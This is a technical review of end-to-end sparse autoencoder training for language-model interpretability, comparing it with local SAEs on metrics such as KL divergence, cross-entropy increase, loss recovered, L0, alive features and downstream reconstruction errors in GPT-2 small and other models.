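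Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, combines the KL divergence with the squared error in reconstructing activations at the SAE's own layer. Karvonen observed that the squared error could be 50 to 1,000 times the KL divergence, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations had been rescaled, so a fixed coefficient that suits one SAE may suit another badly. Karvonen therefore recalculates the weight on the KL divergence for every batch to keep the two terms equal in size. The paper also calls this training "end-to-end", but neither of Braun and colleagues' losses directly penalizes reconstruction error at layer $l$.

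### Why researchers cannot store and shuffle the activations

Researchers usually train local SAEs on stored activations. They run the language model once, stop at the layer of interest and save the activations. They can then shuffle them, so that each batch mixes tokens from many texts, and reuse them to train many SAEs.

End-to-end training rules most of this out. The second run starts from the SAE's output, which changes at every training step, so researchers cannot compute that run in advance. They could in principle save the results of the first run, but GPT-2 small's output distribution has 50,257 numbers per token, compared with 768 for an activation. Stored activations also carry no gradients, which Chen and colleagues note is a limitation of every method that relies on them.

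Researchers can't shuffle the activations of single tokens during end-to-end training, because the later layers use attention and need the activations of earlier tokens from the same text, in their original order, to compute a prediction. They can only shuffle whole texts. One of Braun and colleagues' batches has 16,384 activations from only 16 stretches of text, so many of them are related. Karvonen cites Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who showed that shuffled activations give better SAEs.

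Karvonen also estimates the extra computation needed to train six SAEs at a model's middle layer. The second run and the backward pass make the language model's computation about four times as large. Running the model to the end instead of stopping halfway doubles that, and collecting activations separately for each SAE multiplies it by six, for a total of up to 48 times.

This figure excludes the computation for training the SAE itself, which is the same in both methods. On GPT-2 small that computation is substantial, because an SAE with 46,080 features has about 71 million weights, compared with about 124 million in the language model. This helps explain why end-to-end training took Braun and colleagues only 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. The slowdown can be much greater with a larger model and a relatively small SAE.

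### Codebook features and the frozen model

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) introduced codebooks, which are lists of learned vectors called codes. A codebook replaces each activation with the sum of the $k$ codes most similar to it in direction. Unlike an SAE's features, which vary in strength, a code is either on or off.

The largest model Tamkin and colleagues used was a version of Pythia with 24 layers and 410 million parameters, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. They put a codebook on each of its 384 attention heads and let each codebook use eight codes at a time. The loss was the cross-entropy on the actual next token plus the squared error between each codebook's input and output. The cross-entropy trained both the codes and the model's weights, while the squared error trained only the codes.

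The codes were often interpretable and affected what the models wrote. One of the models generated text about football 7.5% of the time by default and 95% of the time when Tamkin and colleagues switched on its football codes. In a smaller model trained on sequences from an artificial system with 100 states, codes identified the state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons.

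Training the model's weights was important for these results. The Wikipedia model predicted 46.2% of tokens correctly when the weights and codebooks were trained together, but only 31.2% when the weights were frozen. A model given the same further training without codebooks reached 50.5%. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune the frozen version thoroughly. Its task was also much harder than that of an e2e SAE, which replaces the model's activations at one place instead of 384 and can adjust the strength of every feature.

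Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that, because the weights changed, they were interpreting "a new network rather than the original one". Its predictions can differ noticeably from the original model's, because cross-entropy rewards predicting the text well, whether or not the two models agree. On children's stories, one codebook model got 59.5% of tokens right, while the original model got 56.2%. Training the original model further without codebooks raised its accuracy to 59.3%, so most of the gain probably came from the extra training.

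Matching the original predictions with a KL divergence would not fully solve this problem if the model's weights could still change. Suppose an SAE keeps direction A but drops direction B, which the predictions depend on. With the model frozen, the KL divergence stays high until the SAE represents B. If the weights can change, earlier layers could learn to write B's information along A, and later layers could learn to read it there. The predictions would recover, but the dictionary would still lack B. Freezing the model prevents this, but not shortcuts through the existing weights, like the one in the two-coordinate example.

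Changing the model is less of a problem if people then use the changed model. An explanation of a deployed codebook model describes the system its users rely on, and they may accept somewhat worse predictions to have that explanation.

Chen and colleagues instead train the model to fit a finished SAE. They freeze the SAE and the original weights, and add small trainable matrices to the model's layers. They train these matrices to minimize the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, so the adapted model has less freedom than a codebook model to deviate from the original's behavior. However, the matrices still change how the model computes those predictions, and Karvonen notes that some researchers may find this undesirable when they want to interpret the original model.

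## What do performance-explained metrics measure?

Researchers judge an SAE mainly by how much worse the model's predictions become when the SAE's output replaces the activations. Braun and colleagues use "performance explained" for the inverse of this degradation, and Karvonen calls the increase in cross-entropy the primary metric for evaluating SAEs. Researchers report the degradation in several ways, and the same SAE can look nearly perfect on one measure and poor on another.

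### Cross-entropy increase and KL divergence

At token position $n$, let $p_n$ be the original model's distribution over next tokens, $q_n$ the distribution after the replacement, and $t_n^*$ the token that actually comes next. Over $N$ positions,

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \ln \frac{p_n(t_n^*)}{q_n(t_n^*)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sum_t p_n(t) \ln \frac{p_n(t)}{q_n(t)}$$

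The cross-entropy increase and the KL divergence are both in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The cross-entropy increase depends on one probability per position, while the KL divergence depends on the whole distribution. Suppose the replacement changes the probabilities of three candidate tokens as follows.

| Candidate | Original | With the SAE | Cross-entropy increase if this token comes next |
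|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.69 |

If the first token comes next, cross-entropy registers no change at all. The KL divergence is about 0.19 nats whichever token comes next.

Weighting the last column by the original probabilities also gives 0.19. The two values always match because the KL divergence is the cross-entropy increase expected if each token followed exactly as often as the original model predicts. The two metrics therefore differ only where the model's probabilities are wrong. If the three tokens actually follow 50%, 10% and 40% of the time, the SAE has corrected a mistake. Cross-entropy then falls by 0.17 on average, but the KL divergence is still 0.19.

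This can happen with real models. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports that some SAEs on the last attention layer of Google's Gemma-7B lowered the model's loss. The test text differed from Gemma's training text, and on this text even replacing the layer's attention output with its average lowered the loss.

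Both metrics are averages, so rare abilities hardly affect them. If an SAE destroys an ability that matters on one token in 10,000, adding 5 nats each time, the average rises by only 0.0005 nats. Both metrics also depend only on the model's final predictions, so they don't show how the model reached those predictions.

In many comparisons, the choice between the two makes little difference. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes and found that, with the design and L0 fixed, both metrics followed a power law in the MSE. But at the same MSE and L0, TopK SAEs raised cross-entropy less than other designs.

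### Should an SAE preserve every probability?

KL divergence suits anyone who wants an explanation to cover the model's mistakes as well, because cross-entropy would reward an SAE for removing them.

The argument for cross-entropy is that some details of the model's output distribution may be noise not worth explaining. An SAE that makes the correct token much less likely has probably lost something useful that the model learned, but it is less clear that anything of interest is missing if the SAE only moves probability between wrong tokens.

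KL divergence already ignores some of this noise, because it weights each token by its original probability. If an SAE doubles a token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 and scales the others down, the KL divergence is only 0.00003. In the example above, the third token's probability also doubled, but from 0.2 to 0.4, and the KL divergence was 0.19. Shifts in probability among fairly likely tokens still count in full, and there is no agreed level below which a difference is noise.

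The stated aim of end-to-end training is to explain the model as it is, and KL divergence seems to fit that aim better than cross-entropy. But cross-entropy has the practical advantage that the altered model can be compared directly with any other model that predicts the same text with the same tokens.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

An increase of 0.1 nats is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Loss recovered compares it with the increase from ablation, in which researchers replace the activation with something uninformative, usually a vector of zeros:

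$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. The score depends heavily on the ablated loss. GPT-2 small has an original loss of 3.139. At layer 6, Braun and colleagues measured loss increases of 0.228 for a local SAE and 0.099 for an e2e SAE with a similar L0. The table converts these increases to scores using three assumed values for the ablated loss.

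| Assumed ablated loss | Local SAE | E2e SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.7% | 94.7% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| 30 | 99.2% | 99.6% |

The local SAE increases the loss 2.3 times as much in every row. But when the ablated loss is 10, the two scores differ by only two percentage points, and both look excellent.

Ablated losses can reach 30 in practice. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured an original loss of 2.54 for Gemma-7B, and losses from 12.5 to 30.4 after setting the residual stream to zero at one of four layers. Guessing at random among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.45. Zeroing the stream after the last layer has almost exactly this effect, because a vector of zeros gives every token the same logit. Zeroing it at layer 13 gave the loss of 30.4, which is far worse than random guessing, so the later layers must have turned an input they never normally receive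 into confident wrong predictions. An SAE's score includes credit for avoiding these errors.

The baseline also distorts comparisons between parts of a model. Zeroing the MLP output at layer 13 raised Gemma-7B's loss by only 0.045, because the rest of the residual stream stayed intact. An SAE on this MLP that raised the loss by 0.02 would score 56%. An SAE on the residual stream at the same layer could raise the loss by 0.2, ten times as much, and score 99.3%. For this reason, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that the raw increase in cross-entropy may be more informative, and they used it in later work.

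They also argue that if researchers use a baseline, replacing the activation with its average (mean ablation) is better justified than replacing it with zeros (zero ablation). An SAE with no active features can still output a constant vector, and the constant with the lowest MSE is the average activation. Suppose GPT-2 small has a loss of 7 under mean ablation and 10 under zero ablation. An SAE that always outputs the average would then score 44% against zero ablation and 0% against mean ablation. An end-to-end SAE with no active features might score above 0% against mean ablation, because it would be trained to output the constant that gives the best predictions.

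Papers from 2026 still differ on which baseline to use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses zeros. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the average over a batch, arguing that zeros push the model away from its normal activations. It describes the average as a stricter baseline because the average already captures the most common features and lacks only the finer detail.

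Every version of loss recovered ranks two SAEs the same way if they are tested at the same place in the same model on the same text, because each version only rescales the cross-entropy increase. The percentages mislead readers who take 98% to mean that the SAE has captured nearly everything, or who compare percentages from different layers and models.

### How much training would give the same loss?

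Gao and colleagues instead propose measuring an SAE by the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the pretraining compute. The same SAE's loss recovered was 98.2%, with zero ablation as the baseline.

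The two figures are so different because loss recovered treats every nat as equal, whereas improvements get more expensive as a model gets better. Researchers often describe the relation between loss and compute $C$ with a curve of the form $L(C) = L_{\min} + kC^{-\alpha}$, where $L_{\min}$ is a floor that no amount of compute can beat. If an SAE raises the loss from $L$ to $L'$, the fraction of compute that would have given $L'$ is

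$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L - L_{\min}}{L' - L_{\min}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose the floor is 1.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.15. If an SAE raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, the resulting loss matches that of a model trained with 39% of the original compute. For a better original model, whose loss the SAE raises from 2.0 to 2.2, the figure is only 3%.

This also suggests why a small increase in cross-entropy may reflect more damage in a stronger model. Much of any text is easy to predict, so a large model could lose most of its internal computation and still get the common cases roughly right. Its average loss might not rise much, even though it had lost most of what made it better than a small model.

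Few researchers report this measure. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) say they know of only one other method with a published figure, the SAE on GPT-4. They split a model's weight matrices into thousands of simple pieces instead of training an SAE, and estimate which pieces matter on each token. They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, then found the point in the model's training when it had the same loss as the decomposed version.

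| Pieces in use | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important pieces turned down by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss falls very slowly towards the end of training, so an increase of about 0.01 nats corresponds to almost a fifth less compute. Small errors in measuring the loss could therefore shift the measure a lot when it is near 100%.

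Bushnaq and colleagues say their 8–27% compares favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, because they replaced all the weight matrices inside the layers, while Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer. They add that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently, which may not be true. The two groups also describe different calculations. A model partway through a long training run often has a higher loss than one whose whole run was planned for that much compute, so reading the figure off the model's own training curve can make the result look better.

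The conversion has other weaknesses. It needs the losses of smaller or partly trained models on the same text, and the right curve can be difficult to find. A figure of 10% is easily misread as meaning that the SAE has captured a tenth of the model's features or computations. The figure also doesn't show whether the SAE is useful, because a researcher looking for one particular concept may not mind that the altered model predicts text much worse.

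Even so, it is a useful corrective to loss recovered, and readers can make either conversion themselves from the raw increase in cross-entropy and the original loss. Researchers can't tell from any of these numbers which abilities an SAE has damaged. To find out, they would have to test the altered model on particular tasks or read its output.

### Performance at a stated sparsity

A dictionary can easily get a perfect score on any of these metrics without explaining anything. For example, a dictionary could have two features for each of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small's activations, one for positive values and one for negative. It would reproduce every activation exactly, so the cross-entropy increase and the KL divergence would both be zero. But around 768 features would be active on every token, and they would only repeat the original coordinates.

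Requiring a low L0 rules this out, but it does not rule out the extreme dictionary mentioned earlier, which has a separate feature for every activation and so needs only one active feature per token. Reports of performance should therefore include both the L0 and the dictionary size, which is why Braun and colleagues report the number of alive features.

L0 is also flawed because it counts a barely active feature as much as one that dominates the activation. It is ambiguous for comparing different methods, because one active element can compute more in one method than in another. Bushnaq and colleagues measured sparsity in three ways when they compared their pieces of weight matrices with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing a single activation. In some transcoders, one feature writes to several layers, so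 counting only active features would make those transcoders look sparser than they are.

Even at a low L0, "performance explained" includes performance that depends on features nobody understands. Gao and colleagues tried to measure how much of the performance people could account for. They generated simple explanations of features in GPT-2 small, written as short token patterns with wildcards, and ran the model with feature strengths predicted from these patterns in place of the real ones. In the best case, the model did better than a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, but lost most of the performance that the SAE had preserved. This test depends on the quality of the explanations as well as the features, and token patterns are a very limited kind of explanation.

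### Several layers at once

The usual metrics are measured with only one SAE inserted into the model. Researchers who want to trace how features at one layer produce features at another may need to insert several, and the damage to the model's performance accumulates. Each SAE after the first receives activations that earlier SAEs have changed, which is not the input it was trained on.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured this kind of damage in their four-layer model, with transcoders instead of SAEs. They trained a transcoder for each layer separately, using the KL divergence of the final predictions. Inserting one transcoder at a time raised cross-entropy by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, depending on the sparsity. Inserting all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, somewhat more than four times as much. A set of components may therefore score badly even if each one scores well by itself.

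### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. End-to-end training minimises the KL divergence, and researchers judge the SAE by its cross-entropy increase, which is nearly the same thing, so we should expect e2e SAEs to beat local SAEs on this metric.

Braun and colleagues raise the objection themselves. They reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to directly optimise measures of performance explained. This is a convincing defence of the training target, because every SAE needs one, and MSE is also imperfect and further removed from the model's behaviour.

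The reply is less convincing when the metric is used as evidence that an SAE's features carry information the model uses. If an SAE preserves the model's predictions without being trained to, that is some reason to think its features carry such information. The same result is weaker evidence when the SAE was trained to produce it, because the SAE may have found another way to do so. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the SAE produced the right prediction from an activation the original model never had.

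Bushnaq and colleagues, including two of the four researchers who wrote the original end-to-end paper, have since found a clear case of this problem in transcoders. They trained sets of four transcoders, one per layer, on the KL divergence. During training, each transcoder received the original model's activations in some sets, and activations containing the earlier transcoders' errors in others. An accurate copy of an MLP should work on either kind of input. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy, which was smallest when the training and test inputs matched.

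| Input during training | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Activations with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |

The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors in their training setting rather than to copy each MLP accurately. Anyone who looked only at the matched results would have missed this. Bushnaq and colleagues' method gave increases of about 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting, so it was more stable than the transcoders but worse than the best of them under matched conditions.

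The experiment bears only indirectly on e2e SAEs, because a single SAE has no other SAEs' errors to compensate for, and the transcoders trained one at a time were the most robust of those tested. But a single SAE can still exploit how later layers respond to its output. Lower cross-entropy also may not reliably make SAEs more useful. Karvonen closed 20–50% of the cross-entropy gap by briefly adding a KL term at the end of training, but results were mixed on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful SAEs are.

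Stronger evidence would come from properties that the training did not target. For an SAE trained only on KL divergence and sparsity, these include how closely the activations at later layers match the originals, and whether a second training run from a different random start produces the same features.

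## How many features does each kind of dictionary need?

Braun and colleagues found that a local SAE on GPT-2 small activates roughly twice as many features per token as either kind of end-to-end SAE for about the same rise in cross-entropy. The local SAE also uses more features in total, but this result is less certain because the total depends heavily on training settings such as the learning rate.

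### SAEs with similar performance

The table compares SAEs that raise cross-entropy by similar amounts at the same position in the model.

| Position | SAE | L0 | Alive features | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| | E2e | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| | E2e+downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| Before layer 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
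| | E2e | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| | E2e+downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| Before layer 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| | E2e | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| | E2e+downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layer 6, the local SAE activates 2.5 times as many features as the e2e SAE and 1.9 times as many as the e2e+downstream SAE. The 1.9 ratio is too low because the e2e+downstream SAE also damages the predictions less, and a local SAE would need more than 69 active features to match it. At layer 10, the corresponding ratios are 2.6 and 2.3, which are somewhat too high because the local SAE has the smallest cross-entropy increase.

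The e2e SAE has the lowest L0 at every position, but its lead over the e2e+downstream SAE at layer 6 is smaller than it looks. Linear interpolation between two e2e SAEs at that layer suggests that an e2e SAE with an increase of 0.124 would have an L0 of about 33, compared with 36.8 for the e2e+downstream SAE. The e2e+downstream SAE has far fewer alive features at layers 2 and 6. L0 matters more for explaining a single prediction, and the number of alive features matters more for labelling the whole dictionary.

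### SAEs with similar sparsity

One can also compare how much the SAEs worsen the model's predictions at roughly the same L0. Three of the end-to-end SAEs in this table also appear in the table above.

| Position | SAE | L0 | Alive features | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 2 | Local | 18.4 | 18,000 | 0.101 |
| | E2e | 18.6 | 20,000 | 0.043 |
| | E2e+downstream | 17.9 | 15,000 | 0.039 |
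| Before layer 6 | Local | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| | E2e | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| | E2e+downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| Before layer 10 | Local | 74.9 | 28,000 | 0.202 |
| | E2e | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| | E2e+downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The e2e SAE's increase is 43% of the local SAE's at layers 2 and 6, and 65% at layer 10. The e2e+downstream SAE's increase is 39% of the local SAE's at layer 2, 54% at layer 6 and 71% at layer 10.

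Braun and colleagues report that at layer 6 both kinds of end-to-end SAE increase cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as the local SAE does at the same L0. Because an L1 penalty doesn't let a researcher choose L0 exactly, they plotted cross-entropy increase against L0 for SAEs with different penalties and joined neighbouring points with straight lines (linear interpolation). They compared these lines for L0 between 50 and 300. They set the upper limit well below 768, the size of the activation, and the lower limit where the cross-entropy increase starts to climb steeply.

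By a rough estimate, the layer 6 figures above are consistent with the reported 45%. The local SAEs with an L0 of 42.8 and 69.4 have increases of 0.228 and 0.144, and interpolating linearly between them gives about 0.205 at an L0 of 50. The e2e SAE has an increase of 0.099 at an L0 of 39.7, and more active features should lower it. Its increase at an L0 of 50 should therefore be less than 48% of the local SAE's. The gap at layer 10 looks smaller, so the 45% should not be generalized to the whole model.

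### Is this a Pareto improvement?

A Pareto improvement makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. Braun and colleagues describe end-to-end training as a Pareto improvement in L0, the number of alive features and the increase in cross-entropy. The comparison leaves out training time, which gets longer.

A larger sparsity penalty lowers L0 but raises cross-entropy, so the paper compares the SAEs across a range of penalties. For a given L0, or a given number of alive features, end-to-end SAEs raise cross-entropy less than standard SAEs do.

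In the first table, the e2e+downstream SAEs at layers 2 and 6 have a lower L0, fewer alive features and a smaller cross-entropy increase than the local SAEs at the same layers.

The plain e2e SAE needs fewer features than the local SAE for a given performance, but it doesn't necessarily use fewer at a given L0. When L0 is similar, it has more alive features than the local SAE at layer 2 (20,000 against 18,000) and at layer 6 (25,000 against 21,000). But a local SAE with 26,000 alive features at layer 6 raises the loss by 0.144, while the e2e SAE, with 25,000, raises it by 0.099.

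In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) also found that end-to-end training left more features alive at a fixed L0. They worked at layer 7 of GPT-2 small and counted a feature as dead if it stayed off for five batches in a row. At an L0 of 32, 43% of a TopK SAE's features were dead, compared with 29% of an end-to-end SAE's. At an L0 of 64, the shares were 26% and 16%.

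Olmo and colleagues treat dead features as unused capacity, so they prefer a lower share of them. Braun and colleagues prefer a dictionary with fewer alive features, because it is a shorter explanation of the same performance. The two preferences are compatible. Fewer alive features are only better when the SAEs being compared explain the same amount of performance, though. Otherwise, the SAE with fewer may simply have missed some.

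### More training and larger dictionaries

End-to-end training uses more compute, so a local SAE might perform as well if it had the same resources. Braun and colleagues tested this at layer 6. They enlarged the local dictionary from 46,080 features to 76,800 and, in a separate test, doubled the training data from 400,000 samples to 800,000. Neither change noticeably improved the local SAE's performance at a given L0. Doubling the data would increase the local SAE's training time from 4 hours 45 minutes to about 9.5 hours, close to the 11 hours 20 minutes that an e2e SAE took on the original data.

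The e2e SAE kept improving up to 800,000 training samples, though by less each time, while the e2e+downstream SAE stopped improving at 400,000. The main comparison therefore probably doesn't disadvantage the local SAE by cutting its training short.

Braun and colleagues also repeated some runs with a second random seed, which changed the SAE's starting values and the texts used for training and evaluation. The scores were similar. They did not run significance tests on the differences between methods, because that would have required many more training runs.

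The advantage also appeared in the much smaller TinyStories-1M. Halfway through its eight layers, e2e SAEs had clearly lower L0 and fewer alive features than local SAEs with the same cross-entropy increase. Most of these runs compared only local and e2e SAEs, so they provide less evidence about the e2e+downstream method.

### The learning rate and the number of alive features

None of the three losses penalises the number of alive features, but other parts of the training affect it. A smaller dictionary therefore may not be independent evidence that end-to-end training avoids features the model doesn't need.

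Braun and colleagues noticed that SAEs with larger gradients during training tended to end up with fewer alive features. Among the layer 6 SAEs in the first table, the local SAE had an average gradient size of 0.12 and 26,000 alive features, the e2e SAE had 0.59 and 22,000, and the e2e+downstream SAE had 3.27 and 15,000. One possible reason is that a large change to the encoder can push a feature below its threshold on every token, after which it can stay dead.

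The researchers varied the learning rate for all three kinds of SAE at layers 2, 6 and 10. Rates above the usual 0.0005 gave fewer alive features for the same cross-entropy increase. Up to a point, raising the rate increased L0 only slightly, and the trade-off between L0 and cross-entropy could improve for very sparse SAEs. But high rates could also make L0 rise slowly during training after its initial fall, especially in later layers, so they kept the rate at 0.0005 in the main experiments.

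This shows that the learning rate matters, but not that gradient size explains the differences between the methods. All the SAEs were trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a larger gradient does not necessarily produce a larger change. Larger gradients also did not always go with fewer alive features. At layer 10, the e2e+downstream SAE had the smallest gradient of the three, 0.24, but fewer alive features than the local SAE. At layer 2, in the comparison at similar L0, the e2e SAE had a gradient almost eight times as large as the local SAE's, and more alive features.

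The learning rate had a stronger effect on the end-to-end SAEs than on the local ones, so raising it for both would probably widen the gap in alive features. The confound therefore casts more doubt on the gap's size than on its direction.

Dictionaries that were larger at the start of training also ended up with more alive features at layer 6 in all three methods, but the gains in performance levelled off at about 60 features per dimension. Preliminary tests on TinyStories-1M gave good results with only five features per dimension, not all of them alive. To increase the number of alive features, Gao and colleagues start each encoder as a copy of the dictionary and add a loss that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. Only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature SAE were dead.

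A count such as 26,000 is therefore the number of features that one training recipe left alive. It is not an estimate of how many features a local SAE needs to reach a given performance, much less of how many variables GPT-2 small uses at that layer.

### Do local SAEs split features more?

If local SAEs use features for distinctions that don't affect the language model's predictions, their dictionaries should contain more near-duplicates. Braun and colleagues looked for these by measuring the cosine similarity between each feature's direction and the most similar other direction in the same dictionary, then averaging over all features.

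At layer 6, among SAEs with similar cross-entropy increases, the local SAE's average was 0.04 higher than the e2e+downstream SAE's (95% confidence interval 0.037 to 0.043) and 0.166 higher than the e2e SAE's (0.163 to 0.168). Across the three layers and the different penalties, the e2e SAEs almost always had the lowest average and the local SAEs the highest.

The measure is only a proxy for splitting, because two features can point in similar directions and still mark a difference that the model uses. In the earlier example, the features for "led by" and "goes by" had a similarity of 0.8 whether or not later layers used the difference between them.

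The average similarity can also be low for reasons unrelated to splitting. In a space of 768 dimensions, 22,000 directions drawn at random would have an average nearest-neighbour similarity of only about 0.15. Such a dictionary would appear to have almost no splitting, though its directions would have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, suspect that the e2e SAE has moved partway towards such a random dictionary. They pushed activations along the features of the layer 6 SAEs and found that the e2e features changed the predictions least. They suggest this is because e2e features are more isotropic, meaning they spread more evenly over all directions, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They leave open how far this applies to the e2e+downstream SAE. If they are right, the gap of 0.166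 partly reflects this spread, and the gap of 0.04 may be the better guide to splitting.

Braun and colleagues found that the local SAE's higher average similarity does not simply reflect its larger dictionary. More features in the same space should crowd closer together, but within each method, the dictionaries with fewer alive features had higher average similarity. They describe this as a sign of less splitting, but by their own measure, higher similarity would indicate more splitting. They suggest that similarity may depend mainly on L0 or on performance.

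The groups of related features are easier to interpret, but harder to count fairly. The group for "by" and "from" contains 31 features from the local SAE and 20 from the e2e+downstream SAE, a ratio of about 1.6, and the ratio for the "at" group is 1.7. The local SAE has about 1.7 times as many alive features overall, so its higher counts in these groups are no more than its size would predict. The evidence for splitting in these groups is instead how narrow the local features are.

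Another group is more lopsided, with 67 features from the local SAE and 3 from the e2e+downstream SAE. These features raise the probability of words that open a new sentence, such as "Moreover" and "Finally". One local feature fires on full stops in technical text and promotes "Additionally" and "Specifically", while another fires on full stops in recipes and promotes "Then" and "Afterwards". A nearby group of mostly similar features has 8 from the local SAE and 19 from the e2e+downstream SAE, so the two groups together have 75 local features and 22 e2e+downstream features. The difference between recipes and technical text affects which word comes next, so training on predictions rewards an SAE for keeping it. The e2e+downstream SAE may do so by combining a general end-of-sentence feature with features for the topic, which would need fewer features in total.

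### L1 penalties, TopK and other limits

The comparison covers only the residual streams of two small models, one of them from 2019. Braun and colleagues say future work should test larger models, other architectures and other parts of the network.

All of the paper's SAEs use ReLU and an L1 penalty, which may hurt the local SAE more than the others. The penalty shrinks feature activations, which adds to the reconstruction error that a local SAE is trained to reduce. An e2e SAE can tolerate more shrinkage because GPT-2 small rescales the activation to a standard size before each attention and MLP computation. Some of the gap might therefore come from the penalty rather than from whether the SAE is trained for reconstruction or prediction.

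TopK SAEs avoid this problem because they have no L1 penalty. They are also a stronger baseline. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs trained only for reconstruction raised cross-entropy less than ReLU SAEs with the same L0. They did not train end-to-end SAEs for comparison, so their result doesn't show how much of the gap at layer 6 a TopK design would close.

Two later studies used TopK SAEs to compare the training methods on larger models. Chen and colleagues found that e2e SAEs with an L0 of 64 still reached a lower cross-entropy than SAEs trained for reconstruction. Karvonen found that training on both KL divergence and reconstruction gave no advantage on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160. The benefit may therefore be greatest when an SAE can use only a few features at a time and so can't keep all the information.

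## Does the model still compute its answer in the same way?

The plain e2e SAE may preserve the model's predictions through computations that the model does not normally use. Braun and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 small. Training with the e2e+downstream loss removes most but not all of these signs.

### Harmless and harmful departures

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, so you can't tell from the sorted list which one was used. The paper is about transcoders, which replace part of the model's computation. An e2e SAE has less freedom to change how the model computes its answer, because the later layers keep their original weights. But those layers can still compute differently when their inputs are unusual. For example, a neuron that is off for every normal activation may switch on for one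 that the SAE produces.

Sparsity penalties can favor such routes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose computation is known, common sparsity penalties can push transcoders to rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. This leaves the output unchanged but gives a wrong explanation of how the model computes it.

Not every departure from the original activations is a problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, separate harmless departures from "pernicious" ones. Let $\psi$ be the computation of the remaining layers. Adding a vector $v$ to the activation is harmless to the predictions if

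$$\psi(a + v) = \psi(a)$$

for every activation $a$ of interest. A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs leave dormant. The harm also depends on what a researcher wants to claim. If $v$ leaves the predictions alone but changes a layer along the way, it can still mislead someone who is studying that layer.

Grant and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE's reconstructions also differ from the model's natural activations, so the concern isn't unique to end-to-end training. An e2e SAE's reconstructions should differ from the original activations, because the method is meant to drop information that the model doesn't use. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from this harmless loss of information.

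### Errors at later layers

Braun and colleagues inserted three SAEs with similar cross-entropy increases before layer 6 and measured the MSE at each later layer. The e2e SAE had a much larger MSE than the other two at all of these layers. SAEs before layers 2 and 10 gave the same result. They conclude that the activations follow a different path through the model, so the model may compute its predictions differently.

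The errors at later layers can overstate how much the model's computation has changed. As with the e2e+downstream loss, an error in a direction that does not affect any later layer's attention or MLP outputs still counts at all of those layers. One could check for this by comparing the vectors that each later layer adds to the residual stream with and without the SAE.

The first token of each text may also inflate the errors. At layer 6, its activation has a length of about 3,000, and the e2e SAE's output there is only 11% as long, so the error must have a length of at least 2,670. In a text of 1,024 tokens, this one error adds about 7,000 to the average squared error, as much as an error of length 83 on every token. For comparison, Lee and Heimersheim report an average distance of 82 between two real activations at this layer.

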